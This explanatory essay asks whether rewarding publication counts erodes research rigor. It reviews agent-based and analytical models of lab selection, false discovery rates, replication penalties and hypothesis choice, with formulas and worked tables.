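# Whether rewarding scientific output must erode rigor or can favor good science

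## How selection can act on research methods

Scientists compete for posts, grants and students, and the people who choose among them often count publications. Philosophers of science such as Karl Popper and David Hull described scientific theories as evolving, with researchers proposing many and criticism removing most. More recent work applies the same idea to research methods, meaning how a lab picks a hypothesis, collects data, decides when to stop and checks a result it likes. If researchers copy the labs that publish most, those labs' methods spread, whether or not they produce true findings. This process is selection on output. The worry is that it could erode rigor, the care in choosing, testing and checking a hypothesis that keeps false findings rare, because rigor takes time that a lab could spend on its next paper.

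Human labs are the usual case, but the same selection process can act on an automated research pipeline if its developers keep and copy the versions that score best. Such a pipeline is a system of AI models that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments, writes up the results and scores or selects among them.

### Variation, consequences and copying

Natural selection requires three conditions: individuals vary, the variation affects survival or reproduction, and offspring inherit it. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) apply these conditions to research methods. Labs differ in their habits, habits that lead to papers help people win posts, and students learn habits from the labs that train them. A lab therefore "reproduces" when a former student founds a new one and, in a looser sense, when an outsider adopts the methods of a famous group.

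Scientists' careers depend partly on how much they publish. For *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025) collected 532 policies for promotion to full professor from universities and government agencies in 121 countries. After weighting by the number of researchers in each country, they estimate that 92% of policies use some quantitative measure of research output and that 61% use the number of publications. They recorded which criteria appear in the policies but not how much each one counts in a decision, and 77% of the policies also include qualitative judgment. In *Five Models of Science, Illustrating How Selection Shapes Methods*, Smaldino cites a study of more than 25,000 biomedical scientists in which those who went on to lead labs had consistently published more than those who left academia.

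Inheritance is harder to establish because students choose their supervisors and share an institution with them. Haven, Abunijela and colleagues (2023), in *Biomedical supervisors' role modeling of open science practices*, compared the publications of 211 doctoral candidates at Dutch university medical centers with those of their supervisors. Candidates whose supervisors had shared data had 2.2 times the odds of sharing data themselves, and 4.6 times once the researchers had checked by hand that the data were really there. For open-access publishing, the association weakened and lost statistical significance when they adjusted for the institution, so some of what looks like teaching may be institutional policy. *Questionable research practices in student final theses*, a survey of German students, found a similar association for a practice closer to rigor. Students' use of questionable practices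 in their theses was associated with how they perceived their supervisor's attitude, although most students reported no such practices.

The most complete example concerns how widely scientists range across fields over a career, rather than their rigor. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) found that students tended to resemble their advisors in this trait, among 87,840 scientists with known advisors. Wide-ranging scientists publish fewer papers a year, and their share of new entrants fell between 1900 and 2020 in all ten disciplines examined. Selection on output would produce this pattern, but a growing need for specialists would too, so the pattern does not prove that selection caused the decline.

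### Why nobody has to cheat

Suppose one lab drops odd-looking participants after seeing the data, honestly believing that this removes noise. A second lab sets its exclusion rules in advance and repeats any surprising experiment before writing it up. The first lab gets more positive results, and gets them sooner. Its students leave with longer publication lists, and more of them find academic jobs. They then teach their own students to clean data the same way, though no one has lied or even considered which method helps careers more.

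Smaldino and McElreath compare selection on research methods to the evolution of the giraffe's neck, which grew longer because longer-necked animals left more offspring, not because individual animals stretched. Researchers in their model never cheat or adjust their methods to the rewards. Smaldino and McElreath also note that widespread misunderstandings of statistics tend to make positive results more likely. A misunderstanding that made positive results rarer would hurt the careers of researchers who held it, so fewer people would pass it on.

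In *The Cultural Evolution of Science*, Wu, O'Connor and Smaldino (2022) distinguish researchers who change course after seeing what an institution rewards from those who change nothing but are widely imitated because they are successful. Deliberate gaming is an example of the first. Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, holds that the more a number governs decisions, the more people will corrupt it. At Nepal's largest university, for instance, publications earn most of the marks in open competition for promotion, with points that vary by journal tier and author position. In *When promotion becomes a bounty on publications*, Gautam (2026) argues that researchers respond rationally to such rules by aiming for volume, and that the rules can encourage fragmented and weaker papers.

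The right remedy depends on whether bad methods spread through selection or through deliberate strategy. Ethics training may restrain a researcher who games a measure, but it does nothing about one who sincerely trusts a bad method and owes a career to it. The two processes mix in practice, as Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge, because a trick that one cynic invents can later spread among people who think it is good practice. Nobody has measured well how much each process contributes.

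### What a careless lab gains

Three quantities determine how many positive findings a lab obtains from a given number of tests and how many of those findings are wrong. The base rate is the share of tested hypotheses that are true. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a real effect. The false-positive rate is the chance that a test of a false hypothesis comes out positive. Together, these quantities determine the false discovery rate, which is the share of published positive findings that are false.

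The pharmacologist David Colquhoun works through an example in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (2014). A lab tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. It gets positive results for 80 of the 100 true hypotheses and for 45 (5%) of the 900 false ones, so 45 of its 125 positive results, or 36%, are false. Suppose a second lab tests the same hypotheses with the same power, but so carelessly that half of the false ones test positive.

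| | Careful lab | Careless lab |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| True hypotheses that test positive | 80 | 80 |
| False hypotheses that test positive | 45 | 450 |
| All positive results | 125 | 530 |
| False discovery rate | 36% | 85% |
| Negative results (no support for the hypothesis) | 875 | 470 |

The careless lab has discovered nothing that the careful lab missed, yet it has more than four times as many positive results to publish. A false-positive rate of 0.5 is extreme, but at 0.2 the careless lab would still have 260 positives, about double the careful lab's total. These figures understate the careless lab's advantage because they assume that both labs test hypotheses at the same speed, when the careless lab would be faster.

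People confuse the false-positive rate with the false discovery rate all the time. Smaldino reports that students with scientific training, told that a test has a 5% false-positive rate, most often conclude that a positive result is 95% certain. The inference ignores the base rate. With *b* for the base rate, *W* for power and *α* for the false-positive rate, the chance that a test comes out positive is

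*bW* + (1 − *b*)*α*

and the false discovery rate is the second term divided by the whole sum. If half of all tested hypotheses were true, the careful lab's false discovery rate would drop to about 6%, and the careless lab would have only one and a half times as many positives (650 against 425). If one in a hundred were true, it would have almost nine times as many. Carelessness pays best where true hypotheses are scarce. Unfortunately the base rate is the one number that, as Colquhoun says, researchers usually cannot know.

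Low power also raises the share of false findings, by reducing true positives rather than adding false ones. In a similar calculation in *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?*, 60% of positives are false when power is 0.3 and everything else is the same as for the careful lab. But the low-power lab gets only 75 positives per 1,000 tests, compared with 125 for the careful lab. It gains on output only if its small studies take so few resources that it can run many more of them.

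Methods that produce more positive results can spread when new labs copy them. Imagine 100 labs, one of them careless. In each generation, new labs replace all the old ones and adopt methods in proportion to the positive results each method produced. The ratio of careless to careful labs then grows by a factor of 4.24 (530 divided by 125) per generation. Although no lab ever changes its methods, about 15% of labs are careless after two generations, 43% after three, and 93% after five.

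### Simulated labs and stable outcomes

Real labs are messier than that, since they last for different lengths of time, pass on their methods imperfectly, and have good and bad luck. Researchers handle these complications with an agent-based model, a computer program in which many "agents" follow simple rules and interact, to see what happens to the whole population. Here the agents are labs. In each round, every lab may test a hypothesis and publish, then one lab closes and another founds a successor with slightly altered methods. The program runs many thousands of rounds.

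Modelers usually represent rigor as a single trait, effort, which lowers false positives but takes time. A second trait is a lab's tendency to obtain positive results, whether true or false. Smaldino and McElreath call this trait "power", but that can be confused with the power of a statistical test, so Stewart and Plotkin (2020) call it "efficacy" in *The natural selection of good science*.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), a very simplified model can supply a "how-possibly" explanation, which shows that certain conditions would be enough to produce a result. To claim that those conditions did produce it in an actual science, one has to compare the model with data, and it helps to check that the result survives changes in the assumptions. When two models disagree, often each result follows from its model's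 assumptions, and the dispute is over which assumptions hold.

Models of this kind differ mainly in which outcomes are stable. An outcome is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. In the example of the 100 labs, a population of careful labs would stay careful if nothing disturbed it, but it is not stable, because a single careless lab is enough to change it permanently. A population of careless labs is stable because a lone careful newcomer publishes less and few labs imitate it.

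A system is bistable when it has two stable outcomes and the starting point decides which one it reaches. An example is a weekly meeting of twenty people whose chair begins on the hour if at least ten are present and otherwise waits. When the meeting begins on the hour, latecomers miss things and come earlier the next week. When the chair waits, punctual people waste their time and start to come later. If twelve members are punctual at the outset, all twenty soon will be, but if only eight are, soon none will be. The basin of an outcome is the set of starting points that lead to it, so the basin of punctuality is every start with ten or more punctual members. A reminder that raises the number from eight to nine wears off within weeks, while one that raises it to twelve has a lasting effect even if nobody repeats it.

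If rewarding output always leads science to settle into careless methods, a campaign for better methods must either continue indefinitely or change what institutions reward. But if science can also settle into rigorous methods under the same rewards, a strong enough campaign can have a lasting effect after it ends, and a field's history matters as much as its current rules.

Selection on output may not always favor the second lab, the one with 530 positives. The calculation that favored it assumed that both labs drew hypotheses from the same pool, that only positive results counted, and that nobody checked them. Modeling studies give three accounts of what decides the outcome. Smaldino and McElreath hold that the careless lab wins unless some other force opposes it, and that replication, the repeating of published studies to see whether their findings hold, slows the decline in rigor without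 stopping it. Stewart and Plotkin find that careful work can persist when effort also leads a lab to hypotheses that are more likely to be true. This makes the system bistable, with careless work always remaining a possible stable outcome. In the model in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the result depends on how many reviewers check a paper's claims and how many rely on proxy review, judging work by easily checked signs of quality, as authors and reviewers adapt to each other.

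## The case that rewarding output degrades methods

Smaldino and McElreath make one of the strongest cases against rewarding output. They argue that existing incentives will "necessarily" degrade scientific practice unless something changes. Everyone gains from reliable findings, but the lab that takes the extra care to produce them publishes fewer papers. Groups often use reciprocity, monitoring and punishment to sustain cooperation that requires individual sacrifice. These methods work because cooperators get back something that counts toward their own success. A rigorous lab gives its field knowledge, which does not add to the lab's publication list. Urging researchers to improve does not help either. In their review, statistical power showed no increase over six decades of calls for it. The decline speeds up if researchers deliberately imitate successful colleagues.

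Sobkowicz (2026), in *Below the Surface*, argues that rewarding output degrades methods in a self-reinforcing process, and links this to Goodhart's law, a terser version of Campbell's law.

### A hundred labs competing to publish

Historical data on research methods are too sparse to show selection at work. Smaldino and McElreath therefore built a model to check that the argument at least holds together. It contains 100 labs, each with its own efficacy (*W*), effort (*e*) and replication rate, which is the share of its studies that repeat published work. Effort runs from 1 to 100, and in each round a lab begins a study with probability

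*h* = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*

A lab with an effort of 1 therefore starts a study every round, and one with an effort of 75 in about five rounds out of eight. If the study is not a replication, the lab draws a new hypothesis, which has a 10% chance of being true. A true hypothesis comes out positive with probability *W*, and a false one with probability

*α* = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*)

The formula expresses a trade-off between detecting true effects and rejecting false hypotheses. A lab could detect every true effect by declaring every hypothesis true, but it would then accept all the false ones too. Effort lets it detect many true effects while rejecting most false hypotheses. All labs start with an efficacy of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.05, the same as for the careful lab in Colquhoun's example.

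Journals in the model publish every positive result on a new hypothesis, no negative ones, and all replications, whatever the outcome. A new finding earns a lab one point and a replication earns half a point, and the lab keeps its points for as long as it exists. At the end of each round, the program picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest of them. It then picks ten again and copies the one with the most points. The new lab inherits its parent's traits, but each trait that is free to evolve has a 1% chance of shifting by a small random amount. Smaldino and McElreath ran each experiment 50 times, for a million rounds each time, and averaged the results.

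The formulas are enough to show the direction of selection. The table gives the expected results for labs that test only new hypotheses and have an efficacy of 0.8.

| | Effort 75 | Effort 15 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies begun per 100 rounds | 62.5 | 76.5 | 100 |
| False-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Share of tests that come out positive | 12.5% | 26% | 68% |
| New findings published per 100 rounds | 7.8 | 19.9 | 68 |
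| True findings among them | 5.0 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| False discovery rate | 36% | 69% | 88% |

In this model, a lab that drops from an effort of 75 to an effort of 1 publishes almost nine times as much. Most of the gain comes from getting more positive results, which multiplies its output by 5.4, while working faster multiplies it by another 1.6. The low-effort lab publishes 8 true findings alongside 60 false ones. That is still more true findings than the high-effort lab publishes, because effort in the model doesn't help a lab detect real effects.

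### What evolved

In the first experiment, nobody replicated anything, effort stayed at 75, and only efficacy could evolve. Efficacy and the false-positive rate both climbed to 1, so every test came out positive. With one hypothesis in ten true, that means a false discovery rate of 90%. In the formula, the chance of a positive result rises with *W* at every level of effort, so selection for publications raises *W* until something else stops it. Smaldino and McElreath call this case unrealistic because no lab could get away with confirming everything.

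They then supposed that institutions could hold efficacy at 0.8, because some parts of it, such as statistical power, are measurable. Only effort could then evolve, and it fell. At the minimum effort of 1, two thirds of false hypotheses test positive and 88% of published findings are false. That false-positive rate may not be far beyond what honest researchers can reach with loose methods. Sobkowicz cites a 2011 study by Simmons and colleagues in which undisclosed flexibility in analyzing data could raise a nominal rate of 5% to about 60%.

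### Why heavy penalties did not save rigor

Replication should hurt careless labs, because false findings are the most likely to fail when repeated. Smaldino and McElreath tested this idea in a model with conditions that favored it. At the start, 1% of studies were replications, and the replication rate could evolve along with effort. A lab gained 0.1 points when another lab confirmed its finding and lost 100 when a replication failed. Effort still collapsed. They reported that the replication rate rose slowly to about 8%. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, traced that figure to a coding error but did not overturn the conclusion about effort. Once effort is low enough, a new study earns more points than a replication. At minimum effort, a new study earns 0.68 points on average, while a replication always earns 0.5.

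Smaldino and McElreath next imposed fixed replication rates, as high as half of all studies. Effort declined more slowly but still fell to its minimum.

Their explanation is that the most successful labs will always be those that cut corners and escape detection. To show this, they built a simpler version of the model in which nothing evolves. Half the labs are careful, with an effort of 75, and half are careless, with an effort of 15. They compete for 110 rounds, roughly a lab's lifetime. As replications become more common, the careful labs can overtake the careless ones on average because they suffer fewer penalties, but the highest scores still go to careless labs.

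A rough calculation from these settings shows how both can be true. Suppose that 1% of studies are replications. Over the 110 rounds, a careless lab publishes about 22 new findings and a careful lab about 9. Around half of the careless labs have at least one failed replication, which lowers the careless average to about −45 points, compared with about −10 for careful labs. But the other half keep their roughly 22 points, and few careful labs come near that. If the program copies only the best of ten labs picked at random, the averages don't matter, and about 19 groups in 20 will include a careless lab with no failed replications.

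This explanation weakens as checking becomes more common. If 5% of studies are replications, the same calculation gives only about one careless lab in 28 a clean record, and most groups of ten would contain none. Luck can hardly explain, then, why effort collapsed even when half of all studies were replications. The size of the literature probably matters more. In the evolving model, labs choose what to replicate at random from up to a million published results. A hundred labs that spend half their time on replication can carry out at most 5,000 replications in the hundred rounds that a lab typically lasts. Once the literature has filled up, most labs will close before anyone fails to replicate their work, so the 100-point penalty is rarely applied. The experiment is good evidence that harsh but rare punishment cannot protect rigor, though it doesn't show what prompt and frequent checking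 would do.

Smaldino and McElreath do not recommend such penalties. Careful labs also publish some false findings, a failed replication may itself be wrong, and replication is difficult or impossible in some fields, such as those that rely on historical data.

### Small studies as a career strategy

Higginson and Munafò (2016), in *Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions*, reach a similar conclusion with no copying between labs at all. They ask what one rational researcher should do to get ahead. The researcher has a fixed budget (*T*) of 2,000 observations and decides what share of it (*θ*) to spend on exploratory studies, which look for new effects, and how large to make each one. The rest goes to large confirmatory studies, which have a good chance of publication whatever they find. Journals publish exploratory studies only if the result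 is statistically significant. The number of exploratory papers is

*N* = [*θT* / (*k* + 2*S*)] × *A* × [*bW* + (1 − *b*)*α*]

Here *k* is the resources needed to set up a study, equal to those for 20 observations, *S* is the sample size, and *A* is the chance that an editor accepts a study of that size. The last bracket is the chance of a positive result, with *W* now meaning ordinary statistical power. The false-positive rate stays at 0.05, so no researcher in this model tests carelessly, and researchers can save resources only by running smaller studies, which have less power.

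Suppose that one hypothesis in five is true. A study with 80% power then has a 20% chance of a positive result, and one in five of those positives is false. With 15% power, the chance is only 7%, and more than half of the positives are false. The larger study is almost three times as likely to produce a paper. But if it costs more than about three times as much, spending the same budget on small studies produces more papers, as long as editors don't reject too many of them for their size. False positives favor small studies because 5% of false hypotheses test positive however few observations the researcher collects. Higginson and Munafò calculate that the best sample size would be four times as large if false positives earned a researcher nothing.

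For parameter values taken from the scientific literature, the best strategy is to spend most of the budget on exploratory studies with 10–40% statistical power. About half of the resulting papers reach wrong conclusions.

The details complicate the usual complaint about counting papers. Higginson and Munafò give each researcher a career value of

*V* = *γN* + 1 − e^(−*φM*)

where *M* is the total number of publications, *γ* is a bonus for novel findings, and *φ* sets how quickly extra papers stop mattering. (The e in this formula is the mathematical constant, not effort.) Current incentives, in their view, combine a high *γ* with a high *φ*. Britain's national research assessment, for instance, asked researchers for only their four best outputs. Science does better in the model if evaluators care less about novelty and count *more* of each person's papers, because confirmatory work then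 becomes worth doing. The damage here comes from prizing a few striking results, and a longer list of ordinary ones would be an improvement. Even so, the change does little for the exploratory studies themselves. In one comparison, their best level of power rises only from about 15% to 20%.

### Funding that follows publications

*Modelling science trustworthiness under publish or perish pressure* (Grimes, Bauch and Ioannidis, 2018) divides scientists into three groups that never change their behavior. Diligent researchers start with 65% of the funding and submit only 5% of the false positives they find. Careless researchers start with 33% and submit 10% of theirs. An unethical group starts with the remaining 2% and screens its results as carefully as the diligent group, but adds some dubious or manipulated ones. Journals reserve 90% of their limited space for positive results. In each funding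 cycle, the groups receive money in proportion to what they published in the previous cycle.

The differences in output are small. In the standard case, for every 100 results, diligent researchers submit 21 positive ones, careless researchers 22 and unethical researchers almost 27. Even so, after one cycle the diligent group's funding shrinks by about 2%, while the careless group's grows by about 2% and the unethical group's by about 22%. These changes compound, and the share of published findings that are reproducible falls. It falls furthest in fields where most positive results are already false, and a shrinking research budget makes the decline worse.

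Funders would have to detect and punish about 77% of published fraud before the number of unethical researchers began to fall, and careless researchers would replace many of them. A large reward for diligence moves money toward careful work, but reproducibility still declines slowly unless fraud is also punished. The best results came when journals ignored whether a finding was positive, but Grimes and colleagues think the top journals are unlikely to adopt this policy.

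In this model, careless researchers save no time, so methods can decay even when rigor isn't slower. But Grimes and colleagues assume that the diligent group starts with lower output, and their model shows only how that small disadvantage compounds.

### The assumptions that carry the result

Three models that agree make a stronger case than one, but their agreement adds less support when they share assumptions. Smaldino and McElreath say their conclusion should hold as long as negative results are harder to publish or scientists can produce results faster by putting in less effort. They did not run a full sensitivity analysis, which would have varied all the settings systematically. The argument depends mostly on four assumptions, some better supported than others.

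Smaldino and McElreath argue at most length for their assumption that researchers tend to copy the methods of those who publish more. They describe search committees that look at the number of papers and the prestige of the journals. They also cite evolutionary biologists hired by CNRS, the French national research organization. Those hired in 2005 had 12.5 papers on average, and those hired in 2013 had 22. They concede that a field can keep its methods from degrading if it gives enough weight to the importance and quality of a person's work.

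*More Papers, Not More Output* (Leibel, 2026) shows that such figures can mislead. Leibel compared researchers in five fields who began publishing in the late 1990s with those who began in the early 2010s. Over their first ten years, the later group appeared on 22% to 46% more papers, and those papers had 39% to 62% more authors. After Leibel divided the credit for each paper among its authors, output had risen by 8% in chemistry and materials science, fallen by 9% in the life sciences, and barely changed elsewhere. So researchers can lengthen their publication lists by sharing papers, without working less carefully, and the 2016 model leaves out this option. Because selection on output compares rivals for the same job, Leibel's comparison between generations does not refute it. But if committees count shared papers in full, they may be selecting for collaboration as much as for carelessness.

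The argument for assuming that reviewers do not see effort is shorter. Smaldino and McElreath note, plausibly, that reviewers find false positives notoriously hard to spot. Their model goes further by assuming that a new positive result gets published no matter how little care went into it. Higginson and Munafò relax this assumption a little by letting editors favor larger samples. As the editors become stricter, statistical power rises and the share of correct findings approaches 100%, although exploratory work eventually disappears. Genomics and particle physics already demand very strong statistical evidence. Liu and colleagues relax the assumption further by letting the evaluators adapt. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on what reviewers can see.

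Smaldino and McElreath assume that effort slows a lab down, reduces its positive results, and brings nothing that counts toward success. The slowdown is easy to accept, and they report that its exact shape does not matter. The assumption that effort never helps a lab detect true effects is harder to accept, since a larger and cleaner dataset should help. They reply that researchers tend to reason as if their hypothesis were true and adjust their methods until the effect appears, so their ability to detect true effects stays high with or without effort. They admit that, for researchers who fix their procedures in advance, treating this ability as separate from effort is "a narrative convenience". Linking the two does not necessarily favor rigor, since larger samples reveal more true effects in Higginson and Munafò's model, but researchers still succeed more by running small studies.

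Stewart and Plotkin object to the formula for false positives. As efficacy approaches 1, the term that contains effort vanishes, so the false-positive rate approaches 1 regardless of effort. At an effort of 75, the rate is 0.05 when efficacy is 0.8, about 0.57 when it is 0.99, and 1 when it is 1. A careful lab can therefore label every hypothesis true, which Stewart and Plotkin call a pathology. They argue that only a lab making the minimum effort should do this. The objection is right, and it undermines the first experiment, in which effort stayed at 75. It weakens the second much less, because there efficacy stayed at 0.8 while effort fell. Stewart and Plotkin's own formula avoids the problem, and they still find that effort collapses as long as labs choose their hypotheses blindly.

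The least supported assumption is that scientists choose hypotheses blindly. Stewart and Plotkin compare this to drawing hypotheses from a bag with one's eyes closed. Smaldino and McElreath defend their base rate of 10%, saying it may be generous for many fields, but they give no reason why it should be the same for every lab. They remark that hypotheses with firm theoretical grounding make positive results more trustworthy and take more work to develop, yet in their model extra effort never leads to a better hypothesis. Higginson and Munafò also fix the base rate in advance, and Grimes and colleagues give all their groups the same mix of true and false positives.

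Judging by the 2016 model, careful labs could narrow the gap in output by choosing better hypotheses. If about 36% of its hypotheses were true, a lab with an effort of 75 would publish as much as a lab with an effort of 15 that chose its hypotheses blindly. But even if all its hypotheses were true, the careful lab would publish only 50 findings per 100 rounds, while a lab at the minimum effort, which calls most hypotheses true, would publish 68.

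## The case that selection can favor rigor when effort finds better hypotheses

Stewart and Plotkin add a benefit of effort that the 2016 model lacks. A lab that works harder, by reading more widely or by building a mathematical model of what it studies, can pick hypotheses that are more likely to be true, and true hypotheses also produce positive results. In their model, labs that compete to publish can therefore keep rigorous methods even without any replication. The formulas and figures that follow come from their 2020 preprint of the work, which they published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in May 2021.

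### From effort to publications

Labs again have an efficacy (*W*) and an effort (*e*), and effort now runs from 1 upward without limit. The chance that a lab's chosen hypothesis is true depends on effort:

*b* = [*b*₀ + *b*₁(*e* − 1)] / *e*

Here *b*₀ is the base rate for a lab that chooses blindly, and *b*₁ is the highest rate a lab can reach through theory and reading. A lab with an effort of 1 has a rate of *b*₀. An effort of 2 raises the rate halfway from *b*₀ to *b*₁, and an effort of 10 raises it nine tenths of the way, so the first extra effort helps most.

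The lab then tests the hypothesis. Its statistical power (*P*) is

*P* = *We* / [1 + *γ*(*e* − 1)]

where *γ* sets how many true effects a strict lab misses. If *γ* is 1, strictness costs nothing and power equals efficacy. If *γ* is 2, power falls toward half of efficacy as effort grows. The false-positive rate is

*α* = (*W*/*θ*) × [1 + (*θ* − 1)*e*] / [1 + (*θ* − *W*)(*e* − 1)]

where *θ* stands for the quality of a field's methods. When efficacy is 1, the false-positive rate falls from 1 at the minimum effort toward 1/*θ*, which Stewart and Plotkin call the technical minimum. With a *θ* of 25, for example, no amount of care can bring the rate below 4%.

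Journals publish only positive results, so a lab's output of new findings is

*ρ* = (1 − *η* log₁₀ *e*) × (1 − *r*) × [*bP* + (1 − *b*)*α*]

The first factor is the lab's speed, where *η* sets how much effort slows it (0.2 in the 2016 model). The second removes the share of studies, *r*, that the lab devotes to replication. The last is the chance of a positive result, which is the same sum as in Colquhoun's example, except that the base rate now depends on the lab.

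Efficacy raises output at every level of effort, so it climbs to 1, as in the 2016 model. Effort slows the lab down, removes false positives and, if *γ* is above 1, removes some true positives too. Its only direct benefit is better hypotheses, which yield more true findings per study only if *b*₁ is greater than *γ* times *b*₀. In a field where strict testing misses half of all true effects, theory must more than double the chance of picking a true hypothesis for effort to produce this gain.

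### Three simulated fields

Stewart and Plotkin simulated 100 labs with no replication and averaged 1,000 runs for each of three fields. In the first, labs had only weak hypotheses, 1% of which were true regardless of effort. In the second, all labs had strong hypotheses without any effort, and 25% of them were true. In the third, a lab's effort determined what share of its hypotheses were true, from 1% to 25%. Labs occasionally copied one another and were more likely to copy those doing better, while small mutations changed their efficacy and effort.

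Effort collapsed in the first two fields, and labs ended up calling every hypothesis true, even where they got strong hypotheses without working for them. Where labs had to work for better hypotheses, effort rose and the false-positive rate stayed close to the technical minimum.

The formulas show why, and the table gives results calculated from them that Stewart and Plotkin do not themselves report. The calculation uses an efficacy of 1, a *θ* of 25, a *γ* of 1, a time cost of 0.2 and no replication. The preprint does not give the time cost or *γ* for its simulations, but these values reproduce a threshold that it does report. Output is the number of new findings a lab publishes in the time a minimum-effort lab needs for 100 studies.

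| Effort | Output, weak hypotheses only | Output, strong hypotheses only | Output, choice through effort | False discovery rate, choice through effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99% |
| 1.7 | 9.8 | 30.6 | 18.4 | 43% |
| 2 | 8.2 | 29.0 | 18.6 | 34% |
| 7 | 4.7 | 23.7 | 21.0 | 14% |
| 20 | 3.8 | 20.8 | 20.0 | 12% |

When every lab has strong hypotheses, a lab that reduces its effort slightly always publishes slightly more. Other labs copy it, and effort keeps falling to its minimum. When finding good hypotheses takes effort, output rises as effort increases from 1.7 to about 7. If a lab reduces its effort from 7 to 2, it works 13% faster, and its false positives rise from about 4 to 7 per 100 tests. But its true positives fall from about 22 to 13 because it picks worse hypotheses. Its output therefore drops by 11%, and few labs copy it.

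At an effort of 7, labs that get strong hypotheses without effort publish more than labs that have to work for them. But their methods are the ones that decay, because they can slack without ending up with worse hypotheses. In the other labs, that penalty protects rigor.

Unlike in the 2016 model, the careful lab also makes more true discoveries. At an effort of 7, it publishes about 18 true findings, compared with 1 for the careless lab.

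### A low peak beside a much higher one

The top row of the table weakens the claim that selection favors rigor. A lab at the minimum effort publishes 100 findings, almost five times as many as a lab at 7, where output is only at a local peak. If a lab at 7 reduces its effort, its output falls until effort reaches about 1.7. Below that, output rises again because the lab's tests reject so few false hypotheses that the quality of its ideas hardly matters. Below about 1.3, the lab publishes more than it did at 7.

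So selection favors good science only in the sense that it pushes labs toward rigor when they are already close to it. It does not make careful labs the most productive. In the earlier example of 100 labs that spread in proportion to their output, if one lab used the minimum effort and the other 99 used an effort of 7, the low-effort lab's descendants would hold half of all posts after three generations.

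Stewart and Plotkin's mathematical analysis could not have detected this threat because it used adaptive dynamics, a way of studying evolution through small mutations. The method tests whether a rare newcomer that differs slightly from everyone else would spread. As Brännström, Johansson and Von Festenberg (2013) explain in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics*, a strategy counts as evolutionarily stable if no "nearby" mutant can invade it, even if a distant one could. Stewart and Plotkin also ran simulations, but mutations in them changed a lab's effort only in small steps.

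In the same field with the same rewards, selection can favor rigor or erode it depending on how much a lab's methods change at once. The preprint's text puts the steps in effort at no more than 0.01, while a figure caption puts them at 1. With the settings in the table, a population that starts at an effort of 2 and changes in steps of 0.01 moves up toward 7. With steps of 1, a mutant has an effort of either 3, where it publishes 20 findings, or 1, where it publishes 100, so rigor collapses.

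Whether human labs change in small steps is an open question. A student who drops one of a supervisor's checks makes a small change. A lab makes a large change when it adopts another field's whole way of working, or starts using software that runs hundreds of analyses with one click. The developer of an AI system can replace its entire method at once.

A population can stay in one apparently stable state for a very long time and then move to another, even when each single change is small. In *A General Multi-Scale Description of Metastable Adaptive Motion Across Fitness Valleys*, Esser and Kraut (2021) describe mathematically how a large population crosses a stretch of low fitness when doing so takes several mutations. In the worked example, with no replication, such a crossing could realistically go only toward minimum effort. Labs at the minimum already have the highest output possible,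 so a lab that jumped to an effort of 7 would publish a fifth as much as its neighbors and leave few successors.

Stewart and Plotkin concede much of this. In their model, the low-effort outcome always exists, whatever the quality of theory or methods, as long as a new finding earns at least as much as a replication. They report that the basin of rigor is much larger than the basin of carelessness for a broad range of settings. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the size of each basin depends on the scale used to measure effort. They use (*e* − 1)/*e*, which compresses values from 1 to infinity into the range from 0 to 1. On that scale, the basin of rigor in the worked example covers about 59% of starting points. The size of a basin also doesn't show where actual fields started.

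In the worked example, if institutions could exclude labs with a false-positive rate above about 16%, no remaining lab would publish more than the careful ones. A similar limit does much less when every lab gets strong hypotheses without effort, because labs' false-positive rates then settle just below it. Outside checks are therefore still needed when effort finds better hypotheses, but a fairly crude check could be enough.

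### How good theory and methods must be

Stewart and Plotkin find that, with base rates of 1% and 25% and no replication, the local peak that allows rigor to persist exists only if the lowest technically achievable false positive rate is 8% or less. If the best labs in a field cannot get that low, careful work brings too little gain. When better theory gives the best hypotheses a 50% chance of being true, rigor can persist with a minimum above 10%, and devoting 1% of studies to replication allows a still higher minimum.

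The gap between careful and blind choice of hypotheses matters more than the quality of the hypotheses themselves. Suppose a field's shared knowledge improves, so that a lab that makes no effort picks a true hypothesis 10% of the time instead of 1%, while the best possible rate stays at 25%. In the worked example, the local peak then almost vanishes, and it disappears completely if the no-effort rate rises above 10%. Raising the best rate to 30% restores the peak. The 2016 model also uses a base rate of 10%, so the mechanism can work in a field like the one Smaldino and McElreath imagined, but only if theory can roughly triple a lab's chance of being right.

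The peak also depends on how much effort slows a lab down. With a time penalty of 0.2, a lab with an effort of 10 works a fifth more slowly than a lab with an effort of 1. With a penalty of 0.5, it works at half the speed, and the peak disappears. Developing good theory may well slow a lab that much. Stewart and Plotkin picture it as engagement with results across many fields or as formal modeling, and a researcher can spend years on either without running an experiment.

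Choosing better hypotheses would not have preserved rigor in the 2016 model. When Stewart and Plotkin set both *θ* and *γ* to 1, which essentially restores the original formulas, effort collapsed even though labs could still choose their hypotheses. Efficacy still rises to 1, where the original formula makes every test positive. True hypotheses then have no advantage over false ones, so a lab that looks for them only loses time. The finding that selection can favor rigor therefore depends on two changes to the model, one that gives effort a role in choosing hypotheses and one that lets a careful lab keep false positives low at any efficacy.

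### What replication adds and what it can undo

Replication enters through a lab's payoff. A new finding is worth 1 point and a replication 0.2. The original lab gains 0.1 if another lab confirms its finding and loses 100 if the replication fails. With *φ* for the rate at which labs carry out replications and *l* for the number of published studies per lab, the expected payoff is

*w* = *ρ* + 0.2*φ* + (*ρφ*/2*l*) × (0.1*p* − 100*q*)

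where *p* and *q* are the chances that a replication of the lab's work succeeds or fails. The larger the literature, the less likely it is that anyone checks a given paper. The 2 is there because a lab publishes throughout its life, so its average paper is open to replication for only half of it.

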